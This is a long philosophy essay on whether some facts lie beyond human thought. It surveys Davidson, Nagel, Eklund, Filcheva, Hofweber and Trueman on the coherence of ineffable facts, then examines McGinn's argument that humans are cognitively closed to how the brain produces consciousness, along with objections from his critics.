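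The best evidence for ineffable facts would come from a being that could think them. Suppose an alien made correct predictions that people could not match, and spent centuries trying to explain the theory behind them in perfect English, but no one could learn it. This would apply Hofweber's incommunicability test in practice, and it would be strong evidence that people cannot grasp some facts, though we could never rule out that another century of teaching would have worked.

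We might not be able to work out which fact we were missing, even with help. Pruss imagines a fact that only God could think. God would also think the infinitely many further facts that presumably follow from it, and we might have no way to tell the original fact from some of these consequences.

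## Whether facts beyond all human thought are a coherent idea

The arguments from simpler minds, coincidence and evolution assume that it makes sense to say some facts lie beyond all human thought. Some philosophers deny this. They argue that the meanings of words such as "true" and "fact" rule out a truth that people could never state. They can hold this view without believing that human minds are especially powerful.

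### Davidson on languages no one could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a well-known argument of this kind in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), which criticises the idea that a person or culture organises experience through a system of concepts, called a conceptual scheme. Some writers thought two people's schemes could differ so much that neither person could express the other's thoughts. Davidson pointed out that these writers explained their own examples. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi, a Native American language, could not "be calibrated" with English, but he used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences meant.

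Davidson first treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that can be translated into each other, since such languages may express the same scheme. On this view, if someone had a completely different scheme from ours, we could not translate any significant range of sentences in their language.

It is unclear how we could recognise a language that we couldn't translate. A quick answer is that we couldn't, because any evidence that we cannot interpret certain noises is also evidence that they aren't speech. Davidson thinks this answer is right but should be argued for. Defenders of conceptual schemes say that something can count as a language, whether or not we can translate it, if it organises the world or fits the evidence, and Davidson examines both ideas.

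A person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Someone told to organise the closet itself, without touching its contents, would not know what to do. Similarly, a language can organise the world only by picking out things in it. We could recognise that a language was doing this only if it picked out much the same things as we do, and then we could translate much of it.

The idea of fitting the evidence doesn't help either. A theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is simply a true theory. A different scheme would therefore be a language whose sentences were "largely true but not translatable". Whether this makes sense depends on whether we understand truth apart from translation, and Davidson thinks we don't. He relies on a test proposed by the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence of that language,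 a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The first part names a German sentence, and the last part translates it into English. If we can't translate a sentence, we have nothing to put in the last part. Davidson thinks Tarski's test captures our best understanding of truth, so he concludes that we cannot make sense of a language whose sentences are true but wholly untranslatable.

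One might argue in steps that a language we cannot translate is possible. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians really were translating. If one of them seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. This is perhaps not a strong reason for doubt, because if our translations of everything else the Saturnians said had worked well for years, we would have good reason to trust this one too.

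### How much Davidson's argument rules out

Even if Davidson is right about wholly untranslatable languages, there could still be ineffable facts. A being that could think something we can't might share most of our everyday thoughts, and we could translate those. Davidson accepts that we can understand a breakdown in translation if it is local enough, because the successful translation around it makes the failure intelligible. He also accepts that one language may have simple predicates that match nothing in another.

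But Davidson doubts that such failures could show that other people's concepts differ radically from ours. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, and differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, but if the companion saw the boat clearly, they more likely use the word "yawl" differently. We interpret people by working out their beliefs and the meanings of their words together, and Davidson argues that we can do this only if we assume they are right about most things. So when others seem to think differently from us, no evidence can force us to say that their concepts differ from ours and not their beliefs.

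This is plausible when both sides have a sentence and disagree about whether it is true. It is less helpful when we can find no interpretation of a sentence. Criticizing Hofweber, Trueman imagines listening to physicists of the 31st century. We can translate their remarks about the weather, but not their technical discussion. Yet they refuse to assert some of the untranslatable sentences until they have the right evidence, and they draw inferences that combine these sentences with ones we understand. This behavior would strongly suggest that the untranslatable sentences meant something.

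Tarski's test implies that we can't state a full theory of truth for sentences we can't translate, but it doesn't follow that those sentences can't be true. A scholar writing a theory of truth in tenth-century Latin couldn't have translated a modern sentence about electrons, but that sentence is still true. Davidson could reply, as Dennett could, that people can add new words to a language, but he would then need a reason to think that they could extend it enough to translate every truth.

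### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose mental age never passes nine. In Filcheva's description of the case, they cannot represent truths such as Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. One of them might argue, as Davidson does, that it makes no sense to speak of truths that nobody like them could express. That person would be wrong, since we can state some of these truths. There might also be beings who can express truths that we cannot, so we could be wrong in the same way.

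The comparison resembles the one between humans and bees, but Nagel needs it only to show that Davidson's reasoning is unreliable, not that there probably are truths beyond us. If the nine-year-olds could use that reasoning to reach a false conclusion, then it is unreliable, whatever our own situation is.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this reply unconvincing. Nagel takes his opponents to assume that our most general ideas, such as existence and truth, can't reach further than our more specific ideas of the kinds of things that exist. On this assumption, the idea of existence applies to something only if we can form concepts of all its properties. Edward points out that Nagel never discusses Tarski's test, which is Davidson's reason for believing something like this. He compares Nagel to someone who argues against determinism merely by explaining why people find free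 will intuitive. I think this criticism undervalues the example, because a counterexample can show that an argument fails without showing where.

Edward also offers Davidson a defence, using the example of a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. The players show on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child can't follow the explanation and never will, though it uses only concepts the child has, such as king and move. Similarly, there might be truths that someone could state in our language but that no human could understand. Davidson could accept this and still hold that our language can express every truth.

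This shows that Davidson's view doesn't imply that people can understand everything. But the child's difficulty seems to be keeping track of many possible moves, so it may come from limited memory. A truth isn't ineffable in Hofweber's sense if we could state it in words we have and fail to follow it only because it is too complicated. The nine-year-olds' trouble with Maxwell's equations seems different, since they presumably lack the concept of an electric field as well as the patience to work through the mathematics.

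### Whether Davidson is an idealist

Nagel classes Davidson's view as a form of idealism because it implies that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. Edward argues in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* that this is a mistake. He takes idealism to be the view that nothing could exist if there were no minds. The claim that whatever exists must be conceivable by us would be idealism if it meant that someone must always be around to conceive of it. But it could mean only that whatever exists is the sort of thing we can conceive of when we are around. Mountains meet this condition, and they could go on existing after everyone had died.

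Davidson seems to hold something like the second view. He could say that the world had many features before there were any minds, and that English can now express every truth about them. He also writes that he gives up the idea of a conceptual scheme without giving up objective truth.

Edward adds that idealism wouldn't guarantee that we could conceive of everything. People with a mental age of nine can't understand some features of their own minds that a philosopher might. Our minds could likewise have features that we can't understand, even though those features would depend entirely on our minds.

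If idealism means that the world depends on minds, Edward is right that Davidson isn't an idealist. But Nagel could drop the label and still ask why a world that doesn't depend on us should contain only what we can describe.

### Eklund's alien languages

In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund approaches the question by considering languages that differ from ours in the kinds of expressions they contain or in how those expressions combine. The sentence "Socrates is wise" joins a name to a predicate, and so presents the world as containing an object with a property. An alien language might have no names or predicates, and its expressions might stand for something other than objects and properties.

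The last sentence raises a difficulty because it describes an alien language in English. If we can use English to talk about whatever alien expressions stand for, it is hard to see what English leaves out. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) explains how Eklund tries to resolve this by distinguishing between describing something and presenting it. To present part of reality, a sentence must have a structure that corresponds in the right way to what it represents. "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" are plausibly true for the same reason, but the second may be misleading because it suggests that numbers are objects. In a more extreme case, we could decide that the letter "A" means that Socrates is wise. "A" would then be true if Socrates was wise, but nothing about it would show that an object had a property. Eklund thinks human languages can describe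 alien structure but can't present it.

Eklund therefore doesn't think we could solve the problem by borrowing words. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" in a way that has no counterpart in our grammar, and we decide that "F" refers to whatever "flurg" represents. He accepts that "F" might then refer to the right thing, but says we would not represent it as the angels do.

This makes the idea of alien languages coherent, but such languages wouldn't necessarily put any facts beyond human thought, since Eklund allows that people might be able to learn them. If people could learn an alien language, the facts expressed in it wouldn't be ineffable, even if English was a poor language for stating them. Only an alien language that human minds could never learn would involve structural ineffability.

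Richardson argues that English could present alien structure as well. We could let the crossbar of "A" stand for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise, so that joining them represents that Socrates is wise. He thinks similar methods would work for an alien expression. He can't describe its logical form in familiar terms, so he stipulates that "F" has a form that preserves whatever makes the alien expression a good representation. He admits that people might find this impossible in practice, but he sees no reason to think it metaphysically impossible.

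The letter "A" works because we already know what an object and a property are, and can decide which part of the letter stands for which. We have no such knowledge for "F". The stipulation describes what "F" would have to be like, much as calling an alien's truth "Fred" picks out which truth we mean, but neither enables us to have the thought. The stipulation is metaphysically possible, but no human could carry it out, so its possibility doesn't help much in showing what human minds can represent.

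### Filcheva's dilemma

Filcheva argues that the idea of a truth whose structure we can't represent defeats itself. She asks what such a truth would be about.

Suppose first that an ineffable fact is about something of a familiar kind, such as a physical object. Aliens might write it as "E****B", where "E" names the object and the asterisks mark a structure we can't grasp. Knowing that "E" names a physical object, we could infer that there is at least one physical object. Filcheva thinks we can make sense of this inference only if we can understand the structure of both statements. In that case, the structure of "E****B" would not be ineffable.

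Suppose instead that the truth is about something, X, that belongs to no kind we can represent. If any other truths about X have a subject and a predicate, then X is an object or a property, and the first case applies. If none do, then we can't even call X a "thing" in Filcheva's sense, the widest possible, which covers numbers, events and anything else we can say something about. But anyone who proposes that there are ineffable truths about X already treats X as something that truths can be about. She concludes that the proposal contradicts itself.

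One could answer that a truth needn't be about anything, and logical truths such as "if it is raining, it is raining" may be examples. Filcheva replies that people who believe in ineffable truths want those truths to describe real aspects of the world, so they should be able to accept that the truths are about something.

The second half of the dilemma is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks ineffable facts concern things utterly unlike those we know. The first half seems less secure. The simple mind, which can only ascribe one property to one object, can't think that the street is wet because it rained. This fact is about a familiar street, and it implies that the street is wet, which the simple mind can think. But that mind can't represent the structure that "because" provides. By the reasoning in the first half of the dilemma, this should be impossible. Filcheva allows that there is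 a case for saying that honeybees can't represent facts of the form "p because q".

In later work, Filcheva (2023) criticises one of the few alien languages that anyone has described in detail. Some philosophers have imagined "feature-placing" languages, made up entirely of sentences like "It is raining", in which "it" doesn't refer to anything. These languages have no subjects or predicates. In *Can there be a feature‐placing language?*, Filcheva argues that the idea is incoherent unless such a language is ordinary logic in another notation, because its sentences would otherwise have too little internal structure to mean anything. If she is right, this example fails, though an alien language might instead have more structure than ours.

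Filcheva does not think any of this supports idealism. She also thinks there may be something ineffable that isn't a fact or a truth. Her example is the explanation of why anything exists at all, which she thinks people could grasp only through an insight that no concepts could capture.

### Two ways to say "every fact"

Hofweber doesn't believe there are any ineffable facts, although he has given several arguments for them. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, he writes that these arguments rely on a hidden assumption about what people are doing when they talk about facts, and that there are good but not conclusive reasons to think it false.

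Hofweber, in *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism*, points out that a person who fears that their mother will reject them has a very different problem from a person who fears a proposition, which would be much odder. This is some evidence against the natural view that the words "that their mother will reject them" name a thing the person fears, namely a proposition, as "Socrates" names a man. It suggests that the words have another function.

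He argues that "something" and "everything" each have two readings. On the domain reading, "something is on the table" means that among all the things there are, at least one is on the table. On the inferential reading, "Ann fears something" amounts to "Ann fears that it will rain, or Ann fears that the shop is shut, or…", with one part for every sentence of our language. "Everything" works the same way, with "and" in place of "or". The inferential reading explains why "Ann fears something" follows from "Ann fears that it will rain", even if there is no such thing as the proposition that it will rain.

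Hofweber uses "internalism" for the view that a phrase made up of "that" and a sentence doesn't refer to anything, and that we use the inferential reading when we generalise about facts. Externalism is the view that such phrases refer to facts or propositions, and that we are generalising about a domain of them. Hofweber regards the choice between the two views as a largely empirical question about language.

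If externalism is true, "Everything is effable" means that human beings can represent every member of the domain of facts. This could easily be false, since the domain might contain facts that no human sentence expresses. If internalism is true, the same words mean something like this:

That snow is white is effable, and that grass is green is effable, and that electrons have a negative charge is effable, and…

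In symbols, with one part for every sentence *p* of our language:

⋀ (that *p* is effable)

More precisely, each part should begin "if it is a fact that *p*", but this doesn't affect the argument. Every part is true, because we can state that snow is white with the sentence "Snow is white", and the same goes for the other parts. The whole statement is therefore true, so no fact is ineffable.

This version is a little too simple. Someone who points at a piece of wood and says "I think it will float" thinks something, but which thought they have depends on what they are pointing at. Hofweber therefore allows the sentences on the list to contain gaps, which any object can fill:

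∀x₁, x₂, … ⋀ (that *p*[x₁, x₂, …] is effable)

The symbol ∀ means "for all". On the domain reading used here, any object that exists can fill the gaps, including objects nobody has a name for. Examples of sentences with a gap are "x₁ will float" and "x₁ is a real number", and the second covers all the facts about real numbers in the counting argument. The amended statement is also true, provided that "effable" allows people to have names for any objects they like, as the incommunicability test does.

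The arguments for ineffable facts then lose their force. If "every fact" sums up what we can state, we don't need luck to explain why we can state every fact. The comparison with animals also fails, because squirrels can represent fewer facts than we can, but no alien could represent more if we can already represent them all. There would be no hidden facts for the sub-algebra hypothesis to explain.

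Hofweber's argument can be challenged by asking whether people can say what every true sentence in every possible language says. Sentences are marks or sounds, so internalism doesn't apply to them directly. Hofweber replies that a sentence says something only if it expresses a proposition, and by internalism we can express every proposition. An alien inscription that expressed none of these propositions would be meaningless. He reaches much the same conclusion as Davidson, but argues from the meaning of "every" instead of the meaning of "true".

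Hofweber admits that this might seem like a trick and that he shares the worry. The nine-year-olds illustrate it. If their language works like ours, they could list the sentences they understand and truly say "Every fact is effable". They could even truly say "No one can represent more facts than we can", since in their language this too would cover only facts they can state. We could still state facts that they couldn't, so it isn't very reassuring that the same sentences are true when we say them.

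### Why electrons don't depend on us

Hofweber answers the charge of trickery by arguing that internalism has a consequence for facts themselves. If "the fact that snow is white" doesn't refer to anything, then nothing that exists is the fact that snow is white. Similarly, he says, the word "nothing" isn't a name, so there is no such thing as the Nothing. On this view, the world contains snow and electrons, and it is a fact that snow is white, but that fact isn't a further thing in the world for us to represent.

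This lets him hold that what things exist does not depend on us, but that the range of facts that could obtain is tied to what humans can in principle represent. He calls this combination conceptual idealism.

Hofweber's claim is about the range of facts. He denies that there could be a fact, about electrons or anything else, that humans cannot represent even in principle. But he accepts that there were dinosaurs before there were people, and he requires any acceptable form of idealism to be compatible with such knowledge. Electrons would have had a negative charge if humans had never evolved, and nothing people think or do gives them that charge. He even says that if humans had been able to represent fewer facts, there would not have been fewer facts.

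Hofweber acknowledges that this is an unusual kind of dependence, since the facts and their range would stay the same if our minds were different. He calls his view idealism because he uses the word for any view that gives minds a central place in reality, and he thinks human minds have such a place if the range of facts matches what they can represent. By Edward's definition, Hofweber's view isn't idealism, because it allows a world without minds.

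### A third way to generalise

Trueman agrees with Hofweber that phrases like "that snow is white" don't refer to things. He denies that idealism follows, because there is another way to generalise about facts. Logicians can use a quantifier whose variable takes the place of a whole sentence instead of a name. The claim that there is an ineffable fact then becomes:

∃*p* (human thought cannot represent that *p*)

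The symbol ∃ means "for some". Ordinary English has no neat way to say this, but Trueman's paraphrase is roughly that there is some "way for the world to be" that human thought cannot represent. A way for the world to be is what someone expresses by using a sentence, such as "snow is white", and not a further object. Philosophers call this kind of generalization higher-order quantification. Unlike Hofweber's inferential reading, it doesn't sum up a list of English sentences, so there is no easy proof that the claim is false.

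Hofweber objects that English doesn't fit the higher-order reading. "Daniel is annoying Simon" and "That he hasn't eaten yet is annoying Simon" both seem to imply "Something is annoying Simon", in a single sense of "something". The higher-order reading requires two senses, one for each inference, whereas Hofweber thinks his inferential reading can cover both. Trueman answers that Hofweber has a similar problem. The first sentence says something about Daniel, but if the "that" clause doesn't refer to anything, the second can't say something about a thing in the same way, so "is annoying Simon" must have two senses.

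It may not matter who is right about English. According to Trueman, Hofweber grants that higher-order quantification is intelligible and rejects it only as an account of how English works. But if we can understand it, we can use it to ask whether there are ineffable facts, even if ordinary speakers never talk that way. Hofweber would have to show that the question has a trivial answer when asked this way too, and his argument about the English word "everything" doesn't do so.

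Trueman also argues that Hofweber's inferential reading wrongly implies that present-day English can express every fact, because no English sentence states a fact that English can't express. It seems very likely that some facts are inexpressible in present-day English, just as quantum mechanics was in medieval languages. Hofweber accepts the implication, so he must say that we could already translate everything the 31st-century physicists say, or that the parts we can't translate are meaningless. His amendment doesn't seem to help, because it supplies names for objects, and the physicists may also have new concepts.

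These objections seem strong enough to show that the idea of ineffable facts is at least coherent. A defender of Hofweber could still question whether we understand talk of "ways for the world to be" that no sentence we could use would express. This doubt is close to the assumption Nagel found in his opponents, that general ideas can't cover more than specific ones do. The example of the nine-year-olds is a good reason to reject this assumption, because their general idea of how things are would apply to electric fields even if they could never form the concept of one.

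### From what languages represent to what minds understand

In an article published in March 2026, Richardson moves the question from languages to minds. He thinks human languages can represent anything that any language can, but he accepts that humans who used an alien language would still be missing something. To explain what, he distinguishes indirect from direct understanding. People understand a sentence indirectly if they know, believe or perceive that it has a certain meaning, and directly if hearing it leads them to have the thought it expresses. A person might know that an alien word stands for whatever the aliens use it for, and so have some indirect understanding of what the aliens say, without being able to think what they think.

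He therefore proposes to call a language alien if directly understanding all of it requires mental abilities that people don't use to understand human languages, or uses familiar abilities in fundamentally different ways. His example is a language that speakers can understand only by forming mental images. If people don't need mental images to understand human languages, this language would count as alien, even though many humans could learn it. Other alien languages might require abilities that humans lack.

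Richardson's distinction helps explain why the two sides can both seem right. Those who say that language can represent anything can point out that new words are easy to introduce, while those who believe in limits can reply that having a word is not the same as having the thought. McGinn's cognitive closure concerns thoughts, since it requires that a mind be unable to form the concept. The most interesting kind of ineffable fact also concerns thoughts, and Richardson accepts that there may be facts of this kind. He suggests that his stipulations can work for words because other people adopt them, or because the words are causally connected to the world, but that it is unclear whether anyone could give themselves a new thought this way.

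If Richardson is right, we can't learn how far human thought extends by reflecting on the words "true" and "fact". He recommends investigating which cognitive resources humans have or could have, and which of these they use or could use in language.

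## The argument that humans cannot grasp how the brain produces consciousness

McGinn's work on consciousness is the most developed attempt to show that a particular fact lies beyond human thought. He argues that something in the brain explains why people have experiences, and that humans are cognitively closed to it, meaning that none of their ways of forming concepts could give them a concept of it. He argues mainly from how people form concepts, not from the meanings of words such as "true" and "fact", so we can compare his claims with what scientists have managed to think of.

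### Why there should be an answer

A blow to the head can make someone lose consciousness, and smaller changes in the brain bring smaller changes in experience. McGinn thinks these correlations must have an explanation. To him, accepting them as brute facts would be too much like accepting miracles, and he rejects supernatural explanations. He compares consciousness with life, which came from lifeless matter. Even someone with no idea how this happened could be sure that some natural process was responsible. In the same way, he argues, some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain consciousness.

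If McGinn is right, consciousness looks miraculous to us only because we cannot form the concept of P. The theory that explains it might even be simple, since consciousness seems to have evolved well before language. McGinn still holds his view. Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary he verified in June 2026, describes the link between mind and brain as real but forever beyond human understanding.

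Some philosophers doubt that there is a link to explain. *A Study on McGinn's Mysterianism* (Işıkgil, 2016) contrasts McGinn with the philosopher Joseph Levine, who allows that pain might simply be the firing of certain nerve fibres, as water is H₂O. No further property would then be needed to connect the two, but it would still be puzzling why the firing feels like anything. Levine calls this puzzle an explanatory gap and does not claim that it is permanent. McGinn answers that pain and the firing of nerve fibres are two different properties, and the rest of his argument depends on this.

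### Looking for P

McGinn thinks people cannot find P by examining their own experience. Someone with a headache can tell by introspection that it throbs, but not how it depends on their brain, and he thinks paying closer attention would not reveal this. He thinks analysing the concept of pain would not help either, just as biologists could not have discovered how life began by reflecting on the concept of life.

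They might instead study the brain. A surgeon looking at a living brain can see its shape and colour, but not what the patient is experiencing. McGinn argues that nobody could see P there either. The senses present things in space, so a better microscope would only reveal more arrangements of small parts, and he thinks no arrangement of parts could let us understand how the brain has experiences. He asks readers to imagine something visible in the brain that could, and predicts that they will fail.

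McGinn accepts that people can form concepts of things they can't perceive, so he needs another premise to get from perceptual closure to cognitive closure. He uses a homogeneity principle, on which the concepts people introduce to explain their observations are of the same general kind as what they observe. People can get the concept of a molecule by imagining smaller versions of visible things, but doing this with the brain yields only smaller pieces of brain.

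He argues that less restricted kinds of inference would fail too. Scientists can explain why a neuron fires by describing chemical and electrical events, without mentioning experience, so they don't need the property that explains experience either. On this view, someone trying to explain physical observations will only ever need physical concepts.

### Homogeneity and the history of physics

In *Mysteries and Scandals. Transcendental Naturalism and the Future of Philosophy*, Pérez (2005) objects that physicists did not form concepts such as energy and spin by analogy with things in space. The history of spin partly supports her. Physicists introduced it in the 1920s to explain details of the light that atoms give off, and at first they pictured the electron as a tiny rotating ball. But the surface of such a ball would have to move faster than light, so they gave up the picture and kept the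 mathematics. The concept no longer depends on the analogy that first suggested it.

McGinn says mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection. He thinks a mind that formed all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones, perhaps God's, might easily understand how the brain produces consciousness. But humans already have mathematical concepts and use them in theories about things they observe. If they could introduce a concept of spin this way, McGinn needs to explain why they could never introduce a concept of P.

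His best reason is the claim about physical observations. Spin is still a physical concept because it helps to explain the light from atoms, which is a physical observation. The history of physics cannot refute this version of the principle, because physicists always start from physical observations.

Scientists who study consciousness can start from more than that. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book by McGinn, Dennett (1991) describes people with blindsight, who have lost part of the visual cortex. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter makes them choose between two very different possibilities, they can sometimes guess what is there far more often than chance. A theory of blindsight has to explain both the guesses and the missing experience. McGinn considers introspection and perception separately, so even if he is right about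 each, he has not shown that people couldn't infer P from both together.

He could reply that combining the two gives only correlations between brain activity and experience, and that people would still need a concept of whatever explains those correlations. But the letter P is already a placeholder for that concept, as *vis motrix* was for Kepler. Scientists may never fill it in as Kepler did his, but the homogeneity principle does not show that they can't.

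### The bat's experiences

McGinn has another argument, which concerns creatures whose experiences differ from ours. Bats find their way by echolocation, and McGinn holds that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Humans cannot form a concept of what echolocation is like for a bat.
2. A complete theory of how brains produce experiences would explain how a bat's brain produces this one.
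3. Nobody could understand that explanation without a concept of the experience it explains.
4. Humans therefore cannot understand the complete theory.

Even if all the premises are true, the argument rules out only a completely general theory. McGinn says that if we could solve the problem for our own case, we still could not solve it for bats and Martians. Someone might therefore explain how the human brain produces pain without explaining a bat's experiences.

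The third premise is also open to doubt. A neuroscientist who was born blind could learn which cells in the eye respond to which wavelengths and how the brain combines their signals. She could then predict which colours a sighted person would confuse, without knowing what any of them looks like. McGinn would say that she still couldn't explain why this activity produces an experience of red and not some other experience, which is the part that matters. But if a theory that explained this would reveal what an experience is like, people might form the concept by finding the theory. McGinn rules this out by insisting on the first premise, and Dennett complains that McGinn assumes that premise without arguing for it.

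### Failing to imagine an answer

Much of McGinn's argument depends on his claim that no arrangement of parts could explain consciousness. His main evidence for this claim is that nobody can imagine how one would. Dennett counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages of McGinn's book, each introducing a claim that a cognitive scientist would challenge.

People have failed to imagine explanations that were later found. A person asked in 1850 to describe a molecule that would explain why children resemble their parents would probably have had no idea what to suggest. But DNA has two strands, each of which determines the sequence of the other, so a cell can copy the molecule by separating them and building a new matching strand for each.

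McGinn could answer that heredity is a matter of how bodies grow and copy themselves, so a mechanism made of parts in space was always the right sort of explanation. He says something similar about liquids, which are as spatial as the molecules that make them up. Experience does seem different, which is a reason to expect a theory of consciousness to look unlike the theory of heredity, but this doesn't show that humans couldn't think of such a theory.

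A non-spatial property would also raise a new problem. Işıkgil points out that P is supposed to connect experience with the brain, which is spatial. If P is not spatial, its relation to neurons seems to need explaining as much as experience's relation to them did. McGinn can answer only that anyone who had the concept of P would see how P and the neurons fit together.

McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, also appeals to philosophers' long record of failure. He thinks they keep returning to the same four responses. They explain consciousness as something more familiar, such as brain activity, declare that nothing can explain it, appeal to a supernatural cause, or deny that it exists. He compares them with people who think humans could fly if only they flapped their arms in the right way. At some point, he argues, it is more reasonable to conclude that humans lack the ability.

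McGinn offers this only as a hypothesis, and Pérez replies that scientists have since made progress on other old philosophical problems, such as what matter is made of. The comparison with flying also helps McGinn's critics, because people built aeroplanes that let them fly even though their bodies are unsuited to it.

### Thought as the combination of parts

McGinn also offers a guess about why human minds are unsuited to this problem. He calls it the CALM conjecture, short for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". Under this conjecture, people can understand a subject if they can treat it as a set of basic elements that combine under laws, so that the properties of each whole depend on those of its parts.

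McGinn bases this argument on an idea of Chomsky's. People can combine a limited number of words into infinitely many sentences, and Chomsky suggests that the ability to use numbers is a by-product of this. McGinn adds that the senses represent things in space. A mind with both abilities could think of objects as built out of smaller objects, which McGinn suggests made physics possible. But he argues that this way of thinking cannot explain how neurons produce pain, because a pain is not made up of neurons in the way that a sentence is made up of words.

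Pérez doubts that human reason works only in this way. She also accuses McGinn of inconsistency, because he says consciousness is an ordinary natural phenomenon but blames its nature for our failure to explain it. McGinn can answer the charge of inconsistency, because he attributes the failure to a mismatch between consciousness and human minds. He thinks a different kind of mind might find consciousness easy to explain and digestion baffling.

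Quantum mechanics is a bigger problem for the conjecture, because it describes wholes whose properties do not depend only on those of their parts. Measuring the spin of an electron in a given direction gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition of the two, which we can write as *a*(up) + *b*(down). If a second electron has its own state, *c*(up) + *d*(down), we get the state of the pair by multiplying:

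*ac*(up, up) + *ad*(up, down) + *bc*(down, up) + *bd*(down, down)

But physicists can also prepare a pair of electrons whose state contains only (up, up) and (down, down). The formula can give this state only if *ad* is zero, which means *a* or *d* must be zero. But then *ac* or *bd* would also be zero, and one of the two terms we want would disappear. So no choice of separate states for the two electrons gives the state of the pair, and physicists call such a pair entangled.

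The formula for an entangled pair is a combination of symbols, so people can combine simple elements to describe something that isn't built from independent parts. McGinn could say that physicists still think of the pair as following laws, and he suggests that parts of quantum theory may lie "just within the bounds of human intelligibility". But if people can understand a whole that isn't built from independent parts, it is unclear why they could not also understand consciousness.

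### True theories that nobody can grasp

Vlerick and Boudry also appeal to quantum mechanics, to argue that McGinn confuses representational access to a true theory with an intuitive grasp of it. They call it "psychological closure" when a kind of mind could never grasp a theory intuitively. They distinguish four situations that people could be in:

| Could people produce the true theory? | What could they grasp? | Example |
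|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The Earth's motion around the sun |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Quantum superposition, if quantum mechanics is broadly right |
| No | A false theory | The view that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing, if McGinn is right |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone gave it to them | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |

McGinn concludes that humans could not even produce the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry argue that his evidence doesn't support this. McGinn writes that "the head spins" and that no explanation suggests itself, but these remarks describe how confused people feel when they think about the problem. At most, the remarks show that people could not grasp the true theory intuitively. Scientists might still produce it one day and find it as baffling as quantum superposition.

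McGinn accepts that physicists have access to theories that defy common sense. Vlerick and Boudry say that to show that humans cannot reach a theory of consciousness, McGinn would have to show that no possible science could produce one, yet he hardly discusses research on the brain.

They also suggest that intuition may have led us to ask a bad question. Asking how mind emerges from matter may be like asking how an eternal soul enters a mortal body, which no scientist could answer because no such thing happens. They claim only that McGinn hasn't shown that humans can't explain consciousness.

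McGinn has a partial answer, because the homogeneity principle is about which concepts people can form, not how confused they feel. If it were correct, people could not produce the true theory. Vlerick and Boudry do not discuss the principle. But McGinn needs it to rule out P only because he thinks P isn't spatial, and he thinks this because he can't imagine a spatial property that would make the link between brain and experience intelligible. Vlerick and Boudry's objection therefore applies to his reason for thinking P isn't spatial.

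McGinn could also ask what would count as a theory of consciousness. A complete table of which brain states go with which experiences would let neuroscientists make accurate predictions, but it would not explain why any of the entries were true. McGinn believes that if God gave us the concept of P, we would stop finding the link between brain and experience mysterious, so he would probably conclude that any theory that left us baffled was not the right one. Quantum mechanics is a reason to doubt this. It is more than a table of correlations, since physicists use a few principles to explain why atoms are stable and how they bond, but it remains baffling. A theory of consciousness might also explain the link and still baffle us.

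### Dennett's and Kriegel's objections

Dennett accepts that humans may never understand some things, but thinks McGinn reached his conclusion about consciousness without looking at cognitive scientists' work. McGinn had written that explaining consciousness would require a level of description between experience and the physical parts of the brain, and that humans could probably never devise one. Dennett replies that cognitive scientists already have one, which is software. For example, we might explain why a chess computer moved its queen by saying that the program had found a threat to the queen. This explanation describes neither an experience nor the currents in the computer's circuits.

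McGinn can reply that a description of software explains what a system does, but not why it has experiences while doing it. Fodor raises this problem in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books. He thinks computation may explain how a physical thing can reason, which he considers a remarkable discovery. But he says that the better we understand this, the less we see how reasoning is connected to consciousness. Dennett may still be right that the explanation lies at the level of software, but he would need to show how a description of software explains experience.

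Dennett also rejects McGinn's comparison with monkeys, because electrons don't baffle monkeys. He asks for a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn's best example is imaginary: a Humean mind, whose ideas all copy its perceptions. It could notice that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure, and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. His real example is children, who often understand a problem before they can understand its solution, but they usually grow out of this. So McGinn has no example of the kind Dennett wants, though it would be hard to show that any real creature could never understand an answer.

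The Humean mind is more useful against Kriegel, who holds that anyone who understands a question also understands its possible answers. According to Işıkgil, Kriegel allows that some solutions may evade us, but he attributes this to our not yet having made the right discovery, rather than to "conceptual poverty". He thinks this kind of ignorance need not be permanent. But the Humean mind seems to understand its question about the gas, and it fails to answer because it lacks a concept. Kriegel could reply that it does not understand the question. By that standard, nobody understood the question of why heated gases push harder until someone thought of particles too small to see, but people evidently did understand it before then.

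### Asking a question without being able to answer it

McGinn later suggested that people may not fully understand the question about consciousness either. In *Interrogative Closure*, he points out that philosophers ask how the mind "depends on" or "emerges from" the brain, using words borrowed from other subjects. They know only that changes in the brain accompany changes in the mind. Humans may have no concept of the actual relation, and so may be able to ask only a confused version of the right question. This brings McGinn closer to Kriegel, since people who cannot answer the question would also be unable to ask it properly.

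It also seems to reduce McGinn's conflict with Hofweber's sub-algebra hypothesis, which implies that people can almost never ask a question whose answer they cannot represent. McGinn thinks people can ask such questions about consciousness, and he suspects the same of free will, the self, meaning and knowledge. If people can't properly ask these questions, the questions may not be exceptions to Hofweber's hypothesis.

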